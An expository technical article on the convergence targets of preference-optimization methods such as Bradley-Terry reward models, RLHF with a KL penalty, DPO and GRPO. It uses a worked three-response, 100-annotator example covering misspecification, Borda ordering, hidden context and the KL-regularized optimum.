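# What preference optimization algorithms converge to

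## Training on comparisons, and what it means to converge

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training language models on comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same request and marks the better one. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make responses like the winners more probable and responses like the losers less probable. Developers use comparisons because people who could not write a formula for a good answer, or even write the answer, can often tell which of two is better. The approach became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as one of three kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on large bodies of text, along with imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check.

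Many of these algorithms have proofs that, under stated assumptions, training converges to a particular policy or reward function (both defined below), which is the algorithm's convergence target. Two algorithms can have different targets even when they use the same comparisons, and neither target is necessarily the model the annotators would have chosen.

### From comparisons to a matrix

A prompt is the text a user sends to a language model, and a response is the text the model returns. A policy, π, is the model's probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Preference training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, usually a model that developers have already trained to imitate good answers. Each item in the dataset consists of a prompt, a winning response and a losing one.

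To train InstructGPT, whose recipe many later systems followed, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and gave them four to nine responses to rank for each prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

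Preference labels don't have to come from people. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists AI feedback and automatic verifiers among the sources of labels, and Lambert notes that in most of the popular datasets for training directly on comparisons, a strong model picks the preferred response. Sometimes neither a person nor a model judges the individual pair. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, developers took the "preferred" response from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the "rejected" one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B.

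For the theory, most of this detail reduces to a preference matrix P, whose entry P(i over j) is the probability that a random annotator prefers response i to response j. For example, suppose 100 annotators have fixed rankings of three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt. From best to worst, 55 annotators rank them A, B, C, another 40 rank them B, C, A, and the remaining five rank them C, B, A. A random annotator then prefers A to B with probability 0.55, A to C with probability 0.55, and B to C with probability 0.95, since only the last five rank C above B.

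| | over A | over B | over C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.05 | – | 0.25 |

Either A or B could be considered the best response. A is the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the other responses, though only by 55 to 45. B has the highest Borda score, which is a response's average probability of winning against the others, because it loses narrowly to A and almost always beats C. Forty-five annotators rank A last, and none rank B last. Voting theorists have argued about cases like this since the eighteenth century. The following sections compute each algorithm's target for these 100 annotators, using a uniform reference policy that gives A, B and C a probability of one third each.

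### Scores behind the choices

Most of the algorithms assume that a single number per response, its reward or score r, lies behind the choices. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(i over j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

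Under the formula, the odds of i over j equal e^(r(i) − r(j)), so the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. In the example, those two factors are 0.55/0.45, about 1.22, and 0.95/0.05, which is 19. Their product is about 23, so A should beat C about 96% of the time. But the annotators choose A over C 55% of the time, so no three scores can reproduce the matrix. This is called misspecification, which means that no model in the assumed class reproduces the process that generated the data.

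Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, name two ways real preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model. They can form cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and they can differ between annotators. In the example, disagreement between annotators is enough to violate the model, even though there is no cycle and each annotator is perfectly consistent. *From Approximation to Emergence* modestly defends the model as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, without claiming that human values are literally scalar or logistic. That is a reasonable defence of using the model to predict preferences on pairs like those in the data, but it doesn't establish which scores the approximation converges to when no scores fit.

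A reward model is a neural network that computes such scores from text. Developers usually take a language model, give it an output layer that yields a single number, and train it to minimize the average over the dataset of

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

which amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, minimizing this loss is the same as minimizing the KL divergence between the win rates in the data and the win rates that the scores predict.

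The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it appears again in the training of the policy. There it takes the form

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the sum over responses y of π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree everywhere and infinite if π gives some probability to a response that π_ref never produces. With the uniform reference policy of the example, a policy that always answers A has a divergence of log 3, about 1.10 (logarithms here are natural). This is the maximum for any policy over the three responses.

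### From scores to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these parts in three phases, as described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses. They then sample pairs of responses from that model, collect annotators' choices between them and fit a reward model to those choices. In the last phase, the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability toward responses with high scores. The algorithm tries to maximize the average reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where the weight β sets how strongly the KL penalty pulls the policy toward the reference policy. Without the penalty, the policy can drift to responses on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring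 answer. InstructGPT used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts in the three phases.

Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can leave out the separate reward model. The penalized objective has a known optimal policy for every reward function. Inverting this solution shows that every policy is optimal for some reward, namely β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) plus a constant for each prompt. They substituted this expression for the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss. The constant cancels because the loss depends only on differences in reward, leaving a loss on the policy itself. Their algorithm, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes that loss on a fixed set of comparisons as an ordinary classification problem, without generating text during training. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. Other methods do without scores and treat training as a preference game, in which two policies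 compete to produce the response that annotators prefer.

### What "converges" can mean

Authors use the word for several kinds of limit, and a guarantee of one kind does not carry over to another.

A training run uses the empirical loss, the average over the comparisons in the dataset. Many theorems concern the population loss, the average over infinitely many comparisons from the same source. The two can behave very differently. If a dataset contains only ten comparisons of B with C, and B wins each with probability 0.95, then B wins all ten with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. When that happens, the empirical loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, so it has no minimizer. The population loss has its minimum at a gap of log 19, about 2.94. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes the same mechanism, in which finite data can make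 a preference look certain and the Bradley-Terry reward difference must then go to infinity.

Such data are common. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that most of the InstructGPT comparisons were each labeled by only one contractor, so the verdict on a typical pair of responses looked unanimous. A real reward model shares its parameters across thousands of prompts, which limits the runaway scores. Developers limit them further by stopping early. Lambert says reward models are most commonly trained for a single pass over the data, so developers typically don't aim to reach the minimizer of the empirical loss.

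There is also a difference between a minimizer, where the loss is lowest, and a stationary point, where the gradient is zero and a gradient method stops moving. If each response has its own freely adjustable score, the Bradley-Terry loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, and every stationary point is a minimizer. Reinforcement learning on a policy offers no such assurance. Consider a policy that holds one adjustable number per response and turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing them. If training maximizes the average reward with no KL penalty, the gradient for response y is

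π(y) · (r(y) − average reward under π)

As the policy concentrates on C, the gradients for A and B approach zero because their probabilities do, and the gradient for C approaches zero because C's reward approaches the policy's average reward. A policy that always answers C is therefore stationary in the limit, even if C has the lowest reward of the three. A theorem that guarantees only a stationary point does not rule out this outcome.

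An iterate is the policy after a given number of updates. Some guarantees cover the last iterate, π_T, and others cover only the average, (π_1 + … + π_T)/T. If a run alternates between always answering A and always answering B, the average approaches an even mixture of the two, but no single policy in the sequence is close to that mixture. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, sort algorithms for preference games by this distinction and consider last-iterate results more desirable because they apply to the model that training produces. To use an average-iterate guarantee directly, a developer would have to save every version of the model and draw one at random for each response. Averaging the versions' weights is easier, but it produces a different policy, which the guarantee does not cover.

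Convergence theorems often also give a rate, such as an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T updates. The rate describes how many updates the algorithm needs to get close to its target, and it doesn't change what the target is.

### Three gaps

A convergence proof addresses only the first of three gaps between a trained model and a model that people would want: the gap between the trained model and the target, the gap between the target and the recorded preferences, and the gap between the recorded preferences and what people want.

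The gap between the trained model and the target is the one that convergence theorems address. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, divide it with a standard identity from learning theory. Write L for the population loss and f_out for the model that training produces. Let f_data be the model in the chosen class that does best on the dataset, f_class the one that would do best on infinite data, and f* the best function of any kind. Then

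L(f_out) − L(f*) = [L(f_out) − L(f_data)] + [L(f_data) − L(f_class)] + [L(f_class) − L(f*)]

The brackets are, in order, the optimization error from imperfect minimization, the estimation error from finite data, and the approximation error from the limits of the model class. Maier and colleagues argue that none of the three is zero in practice, so a trained model almost surely fails to satisfy its own objective. This alone shows little, because a nonzero error can be tiny, and a theorem with a rate bounds its size. They also treat every bracket as nonnegative, but the optimization error can be negative. In the example with ten comparisons, a run that stopped at a gap of 2.94 would do better on new data than one that kept going.

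Even if all these errors are zero, the target can misrepresent the recorded preferences, as any set of Bradley-Terry scores must for the 100 annotators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states more generally that pooling comparisons from many evaluators produces a single score that depends on which pairs the developers sampled, how they modelled the labels and which loss they minimized, rather than recovering a neutral "human preference". When the model is misspecified, developers can change the scores by changing how often annotators see each pair, even if no annotator's preferences change.

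Reducing preferences to pairwise comparisons loses some information, whichever algorithm is used. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify the different types of annotator behind them. Suppose the 100 annotators in the example were replaced by another 100, of whom 50 rank A, B, C; 40 rank B, C, A; 5 rank B, A, C; and 5 rank C, A, B. Every entry of the preference matrix would stay the same, but the number of people who put A first would fall from 55 to 50, and the number who put it last from 45 to 40. An algorithm that receives only anonymous pairs cannot distinguish the two populations, however many comparisons it gets, but full rankings would distinguish them. The InstructGPT contractors did give rankings, but the team's loss function split them into pairs.

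Recorded preferences can in turn differ from what people want. Maier and colleagues use "misspecification" for any mismatch between the training objective and the developer's intent, which is broader than the statistical meaning above and includes this problem. The InstructGPT team discussed it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, paid to follow instructions written by OpenAI researchers. They worked on prompts from OpenAI's customers without seeing the context in which a customer would use the answer. During training the team prioritized helpfulness to the user, but in the final evaluations they told the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The comparisons used to train the model therefore reflected a different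 priority from the team's own.

Annotators also make mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeler may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong, and Lambert adds that preferences can shift while a person labels many examples in a row. Maier and colleagues see a more fundamental problem in that even one person rarely has a coherent utility function to infer from the data.

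Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not fix this. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a small constructed environment. People value some states as ends and others as means to those ends, and their choices reflect both. A reward function that minimizes the infinite-data loss on such choices mixes the two, and a policy that maximizes this learned reward in the constructed environment performs very badly under the true one. The learned reward exactly minimizes the loss, so the failure comes from neither estimation error nor poor optimization. The theorem covers one stylized case and leaves open how often ordinary annotation has this structure, though the paper also argues that even a slight confusion of means with ends can be enough to cause the failure.

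## What a Bradley-Terry reward model converges to

A Bradley-Terry reward model has a definite target even when no scores reproduce the annotators' choices. Suppose that developers have unlimited comparisons for one prompt and that each response has its own freely adjustable score. Let w(i, j) be the share of comparisons in which annotators see responses i and j. The population loss is then minus the sum, over all pairs, of

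w(i, j) · [P(i over j) · log σ(r(i) − r(j)) + P(j over i) · log σ(r(j) − r(i))]

Minimizing this loss minimizes the KL divergence between the true and predicted win probabilities, because the rest of the loss comes from the annotators' unpredictability, which no choice of scores can change. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that this divergence is an average over pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The target is therefore the member of the Bradley-Terry family closest in KL divergence to the true comparison probabilities, called their KL projection onto the family. If some scores reproduce the true probabilities, the projection equals those probabilities. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) credits White (1982) with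 the general result that maximum likelihood under a wrong model converges to the member of that model closest to the true distribution in KL divergence.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the prediction on synthetic data. They built two sets of comparison probabilities over 16 items with the same projection, one that fits the Bradley-Terry model and one that doesn't. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the shared target in both cases, and the typical error fell from about 0.25 to below 0.1. The average error in the predicted win probabilities fell to 0.03 in the first case but only to 0.07 in the second, where even the target scores give the wrong probabilities.

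### Predicted wins match actual wins

The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), so a little algebra gives the derivative of the loss with respect to a single score r(i). Setting it to zero gives one condition per response:

the sum over j of w(i, j) · [P(i over j) − σ(r(i) − r(j))] = 0

At the minimum of the training loss, the model's predicted total number of wins for each response matches the total in the training data. It can be wrong about individual pairs as long as the errors for each response cancel. Developers often add a penalty of (λ/2) · r(i)² per response to keep the scores finite. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that, with this penalty and every pair counted equally, each response's observed average win rate equals its predicted one plus λ · r(i).

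Suppose developers collect equally many comparisons of each pair from the 100 annotators in the running example. With C's score set to 0, the reward model converges to scores of about 0.89 for A and 1.33 for B.

| | True probability | Predicted probability | True minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.55 | 0.39 | +0.16 |
| B over C | 0.95 | 0.79 | +0.16 |
| C over A | 0.45 | 0.29 | +0.16 |

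With three responses, the errors can cancel only if they are equal in size and form a cycle, so the model underestimates each response against one rival and overestimates it by the same amount against the other. Its average loss is 0.595 per comparison. Predicting the exact probabilities in the matrix would give 0.525, and predicting even odds for every pair would give 0.693.

The most serious error is in the first row, where the model picks the wrong winner. Matching the data on C would require a large gap between B and C and a small one between A and C, which would put B above A. The annotators' 55-to-45 preference for A over B is too weak to outweigh that. Choosing the model's higher-scoring response in each pair agrees with a random annotator 65% of the time, while any scores in the order A, B, C would agree 68% of the time. The target therefore doesn't pick winners as accurately as a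 Bradley-Terry model can, because the loss depends on the predicted probabilities and not just on the order of the scores.

### The Borda ordering

The fitted scores rank the responses B, A, C, as do their Borda scores (0.70, 0.55 and 0.25). *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the two rankings always match if developers choose the pairs uniformly at random. Its Theorem 3.1 covers the loss with the penalty on large scores, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a version without the penalty.

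The proof uses the condition above, which with equal weights makes each response's Borda score equal to its average predicted probability of winning. Suppose r(i) > r(k). Because σ is increasing, the model gives i a better chance than k against any third response. When i and k are compared with each other, the model gives i a probability above one half and k a probability below one half. The average predicted probability is therefore higher for i, and so is the Borda score. Adding λ · r(i) doesn't change the argument, because that term is also larger for i.

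The theorem determines only the order of the scores. Two preference matrices with the same Borda order can produce very different gaps between scores, and the size of those gaps affects a policy trained against the reward with a KL penalty.

Because of this connection, voting theorists' results on the Borda count, a method that gives candidates points for their places on each ballot, also apply to the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voters under this method can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example, 55 annotators rank A first and B second. If 31 of them claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda score would fall to 0.545, just below A's 0.55, and the reward model would score A highest.

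### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for any information that affects annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, the criterion they were applying, facts that only they could see, and momentary errors of judgment. Because the reward model has to give each response a single score, it averages over the hidden context in the way the Borda theorem describes.

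They illustrate the problem with a hypothetical chatbot that advises American high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. A low-income student's ability to afford college could depend on that information. If 80% of users have high incomes and the model is fitted to comparisons between just two answers, one with the information and one without, it scores the answer without it higher by log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. The difference would be the same if the information were worth a thousand times as much to the low-income users.

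This happens because each annotator's contribution to a response's score depends on where the response falls in that annotator's own ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a response's Borda score is its average percentile across hidden contexts, whereas its expected utility is its average utility across them. If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, then under a mild condition on that noise the fitted scores still rank responses by expected utility. But no algorithm that uses only comparisons can recover this ranking in general, even with unlimited data, because populations with different average utilities can make identical choices. This also applies to methods that don't use the Bradley-Terry model. A later section covers how much average utility can be lost by following the Borda ranking.

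They also looked for hidden context in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators labeled half of its comparisons by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreak prompts, requests written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7%, and the model trained on both for 25.1%. They attribute the last figure to Borda aggregation, but almost any way of averaging the two criteria would give a result between the other two. The experiment is therefore better evidence that mixing criteria affects the reward model than that the mixture follows the Borda rule.

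Their proposed remedy is a model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response, so disagreement in the data appears as a wide distribution. Judging responses by the low end of the distribution reduced the jailbreak figure to 13.4% in the best variant. Accuracy at predicting which ordinary answers annotators found more helpful was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model trained on both halves. The distribution helps a developer notice a conflict, but the team's decision to resolve it cautiously did not come from the comparisons.

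### Which pairs the annotators see

The Borda theorem requires equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) warns that it may fail otherwise. In practice, the pairs usually come from a model that produces some responses far more often than others. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) assumes that developers draw both responses independently from one distribution μ. The weight w(i, j) is then proportional to μ(i) · μ(j), and dividing the condition for response i by μ(i) leaves a sum weighted by μ(j) alone. The scores therefore rank responses by a weighted win rate, as Procaccia and colleagues proved for general weights. Here, that rate is the probability that i beats a response drawn from μ, with a draw of i itself counted as half a win.

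In the example, the weighted win rate of A minus that of B is

0.05 · μ(A) + 0.05 · μ(B) − 0.40 · μ(C)

The three shares add up to one, so A scores higher than B exactly when μ(C) is below one ninth, however the rest is divided between A and B. If a better sampling model produces C only 5% of the time, and A and B equally often, the fitted scores are about 1.16 for A and 1.04 for B, so the top response switches from B to A.

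Some pairs may be missing altogether. If developers collect comparisons for only two of the three pairs, the model can fit both perfectly, and the fitted scores depend entirely on which pair is missing:

| Pairs collected | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 0.89 | 1.33 | 0 |
| A–B and B–C | 3.15 | 2.94 | 0 |
| A–B and A–C | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| A–C and B–C | 0.20 | 2.94 | 0 |

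In the second row, A gets the top score although B wins a larger share of its comparisons, so the scores don't even follow the order of raw win rates. None of the last three datasets contains any sign of misspecification. The model in the second row would predict that A beats C 96% of the time, and only a direct comparison of A with C could reveal the error. Datasets commonly have a single pair of responses per prompt, so developers have no such check within a prompt. The only constraint comes from the reward model's shared parameters, which tie its scores on different prompts together.

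If the comparisons split the responses into groups that annotators never compare with each other, the data don't determine how scores in one group relate to those in another. Pukdee and colleagues use a quantity they call connectivity to measure how well a dataset avoids this problem. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on pairs from UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and answers. Two datasets that focus partly on safety had low connectivity to the test pairs, and the models trained on them reached 74% and 75% accuracy. A third, built from Reddit posts, had the highest connectivity and led to 78% accuracy. UltraFeedback's own training pairs led to 82%, with less connectivity than the Reddit data but larger gaps between scores, so connectivity explains only part of the difference in accuracy.

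Near-duplicates have the same effect as uneven sampling. Suppose a dataset of distinct responses gains several rewordings of A and B, and developers compare all pairs equally often. Once there are more than nine responses and only one of them is C, the versions of A outscore the versions of B. Procaccia and colleagues proved that the standard fit with a penalty on large scores is not robust to such additions. They also tested it on descriptions of Paris written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They used the same model to simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions focused on romance got the highest average reward with the original dataset, but descriptions focused on art did after the team added near-duplicates.

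The proposed solution weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. A cluster of rewordings then shares roughly the weight of one response, and small additions of this kind provably change the fitted reward very little. The target still depends on a distribution over responses, but developers now choose that distribution by defining the distance and the space, instead of taking it from the sampling model's outputs.

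### An exact test for misspecification

The earlier check on the example, which multiplied odds, works for any preference matrix. In terms of the log-odds ℓ(i, j) = log(P(i over j) / P(j over i)), the Bradley-Terry model requires that any three responses satisfy

ℓ(i, j) + ℓ(j, k) + ℓ(k, i) = 0

Conversely, if the sum is zero for every triangle, then for any fixed response k, the scores r(i) = ℓ(i, k) fit every pair, because r(i) − r(j) = ℓ(i, k) + ℓ(k, j) = ℓ(i, j). *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) showed that when some pairs are missing, the sum has to be zero around every closed loop of compared pairs, including loops longer than triangles.

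Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the test into a measure of misspecification called triangle-curl. It is the average squared value of the sum above when the three responses are drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. They proved that triangle-curl is zero if and only if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The proof assumes that no preference is unanimous, since unanimity makes the log-odds infinite. Although the paper is about DPO, this part applies to any method that predicts choices from differences in scores.

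For the 100 annotators, the sum is 0.20 + 2.94 − 0.20, or 2.94. A search for majority cycles would not detect this violation, because a consistent order constrains only the signs of the log-odds, whereas the Bradley-Terry model also constrains their sizes. Real comparison data can therefore violate the model even if majority cycles are rare. A later section examines how common they are.

The fitted reward can misrank responses even when annotators share the same true rewards, if they find some differences easier to notice than others. Xing constructs an example in which the true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Annotators readily notice the gap between B and C but barely notice the gap between A and C. In one version, A beats each of the others about 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. Every majority favors the truly better response, but B has a higher Borda score than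 A, so the fitted reward ranks B above A. A 50–50 split between two responses might mean that they are equally good or that the important difference is hard to see, and we cannot tell which from the choices alone.

### What a larger model can fix

The first section called the loss due to a limited model class the approximation error. Wills and colleagues split this error in two. Let s(i) be response i's average log-odds against a random response. The lowest loss available to a class of score functions exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

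(1/8) · D + (1/24) · triangle-curl

where D is the smallest mean squared error with which the class can match the differences in s. For neural networks of a standard type, and with s sufficiently smooth, they show that D approaches zero as the network grows. The second term contains only the preferences and the distribution of responses, so no increase in size reduces it.

An upper bound alone does not rule out a true error of zero, so the paper also proves a lower bound of (δ²/6) · triangle-curl, on the condition that all true and predicted probabilities lie strictly between δ and 1 − δ. In the example, three independent uniform draws are all different with probability 2/9, and otherwise the sum is zero, so the triangle-curl is 2/9 · 2.94², or about 1.93. The upper bound on the excess loss is then 0.080, and the actual excess loss is 0.047. This is smaller than the gap of 0.070 between the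 losses given earlier because a third of the independent draws pair a response with itself, which adds no excess loss. The lower bound is only 0.0008, because the 95% preference for B over C forces δ below 0.05. The lower bound shows that the error cannot vanish, but gives little idea of its size when some preferences are strong.

### Richer representations and harder aggregation

A reward model computes scores from an internal representation of the text, and two responses with the same representation necessarily get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the excess loss exactly according to what the representation can distinguish:

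excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss is the preference information lost when the representation merges different responses. The agreement cost is the remaining mismatch between the merged preferences and the scores. If the representation merges all responses, the agreement cost is zero, because the merged preferences are even odds for every pair and any constant score fits them. If it keeps all responses separate, the embedding loss is zero, but the agreement cost includes every inconsistency in the preferences.

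Suppose the representation in the example does not distinguish A from B. The merged response beats C with probability 0.75, the average of 0.55 and 0.95, and a score of log 3, about 1.10, reproduces that probability exactly. The agreement cost is then zero and the embedding loss is 0.081 per comparison. If the representation separates A from B, the embedding loss falls to zero but the agreement cost rises to 0.070, so the total error is slightly lower.

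Dong and colleagues also argue that the total is often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. They found this pattern in synthetic data and in some tests on human ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi. In the population loss, however, the best achievable total cannot increase when a representation gains detail, because every reward that was available before is still available. An exact fit would therefore show no intermediate minimum, and the pattern presumably comes from limited data or imperfect fitting. Their lower bound on the total covers only rewards whose predicted preference for each pair is no further from 0.5 than the merged preference. The best fit in the example violates this condition, which the paper describes as mild, because it predicts 0.39 for A over B and the condition allows only 0.45 to 0.55. The exact decomposition needs no such restriction, and it explains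 why aggregation can account for a growing share of a reward model's error as the model becomes more capable.

### When the model fits exactly

Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of collecting data that guarantees a perfect fit. If, for each prompt, the winning response comes from one distribution p₊ and the losing response comes independently from another, p₋, the Bradley-Terry model holds with

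r(y) = log(p₊(y) / p₋(y))

To see why, suppose the winning and losing responses are drawn independently. A pair in the data then has response i as the winner and response j as the loser with probability p₊(i) · p₋(j), and the reverse with probability p₊(j) · p₋(i). The ratio of the two is e^(r(i) − r(j)), as the model requires. The paper warns that the model may not fit if developers make each winning response by editing the losing one, because the two are then far from independent.

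The Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 comparisons, which pair a large model's response with a small model's, come close to the ideal case. If the two models respond independently and nobody filters the results, the data satisfy the condition, the triangle-curl is zero, and a sufficiently large reward model converges to the exact scores behind the labels. A response's score is then the logarithm of the larger model's probability of writing it divided by the smaller model's probability of writing it.

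## The KL-regularized optimum and GRPO's stationary policies

The RLHF objective, average reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), has exactly one maximizer, which can be written as a short formula. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, also combines rewards with a KL penalty, but it rescales the rewards and differentiates the penalty in an unusual way, so it converges to different policies.

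### Deriving the optimum

For one prompt, the objective is the sum over responses y of

π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

In an appendix, Rafailov and colleagues rewrite this sum as a single KL divergence. Since r(y) equals β · log e^(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, and each term becomes

−β · π(y) · log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)) )

The denominator inside the logarithm would be a policy if its values added up to one. Dividing by their sum, Z, makes it one:

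π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the whole objective is

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximizer. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor, so the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores has no effect on the policy. The derivation works for any reward function, but it assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses, which is only approximately true of a neural network.

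*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) points out that a policy's value is exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*) below the best achievable value. With the scores fitted to the 100 annotators (0.89 for A, 1.33 for B and 0 for C), the best value at β = 1 is 0.88. A policy that always answers B gets the maximum reward of 1.33, but subtracting the penalty of log 3 leaves 0.23. The untrained reference policy does better, with an average reward of 0.74 and no penalty.

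| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.000002 |

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default in their experiments. At that setting, the odds of B over A are e^(0.44/0.1), or about 80 to 1, although 55 of the 100 annotators prefer A to B. With a uniform reference policy, no value of β makes A the most likely response, because dividing the scores by β doesn't change their order.

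### A geometric average and a Bayesian update

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, describe the formula as logarithmic opinion pooling, a method for merging several probability distributions by taking a weighted geometric average. One of the two distributions here is π_ref. The other, s, gives each response a probability proportional to e^(r(y)), and

π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · s(y)^(1/β)

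Because a geometric average multiplies, a response that either distribution makes nearly impossible tends to stay nearly impossible.

The weights in this average, 1 and 1/β, don't add up to one. If we normalize them to β/(1+β) and 1/(1+β), the optimum is the resulting average raised to the power (1+β)/β and rescaled to add up to one. When β is small, that power is large, so the optimum can be much more concentrated than either of the distributions being averaged. In the example, s is the β = 1 row of the table, and the β = 0.1 row is the tenth power of s, rescaled.

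Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, e^(r(y)/β) is the strength of the evidence for response y, and the optimum is the posterior. For any two responses,

π*(i) / π*(j) = (π_ref(i) / π_ref(j)) · e^((r(i) − r(j))/β)

If the reward comes from a Bradley-Terry model, e^(r(i) − r(j)) is the predicted odds that an annotator prefers i to j. At β = 1, the update multiplies the prior odds by these odds once. At β = 0.1, it multiplies by them ten times, as a Bayesian would after ten independent pieces of equally strong evidence, even though the comparison data are the same.

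Korbak and colleagues point out that, without the KL penalty, the policy would collapse onto the highest-reward response even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The Bayesian view separates choosing a target distribution from choosing a method to approximate it. Reinforcement learning is one method, and filtering the reference policy's responses as it generates them is another.

They acknowledge that the view gives little guidance on choosing β and doesn't explain why, in Anthropic's experiments, average reward rose during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The formula does produce this relationship in the simple case where the rewards of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is d, the optimum gains d²/β in average reward at a divergence of d²/(2β²), so the gain is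 d times the square root of twice the divergence. But this relationship holds across the optima for different values of β, and a training run with a fixed β may not pass through those optima or even reach its own. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy reaches a chosen divergence.

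### What the optimum inherits from the reference policy

We can calculate the influence of the reference policy with the ratio form of Bayes' rule. Suppose response A has a reward 1 higher than response B, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that 73% of annotators prefer A, but the reference policy produces A only 0.02 times as often as B. At β = 0.5, the optimum multiplies that ratio by e², about 7.4, which raises it to only 0.15, so a perfectly trained policy would still produce B almost seven times as often as A.

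In general, response i overtakes response j only if

r(i) − r(j) > β · log(π_ref(j) / π_ref(i))

The right-hand side is 0.5 · log 50, or 1.96, so 88% of annotators would need to favor the preferred response for it to become as probable as the other one. Alternatively, developers could lower β to about 0.26. If two responses have equal rewards, their probability ratio is the same as under the reference policy for any β.

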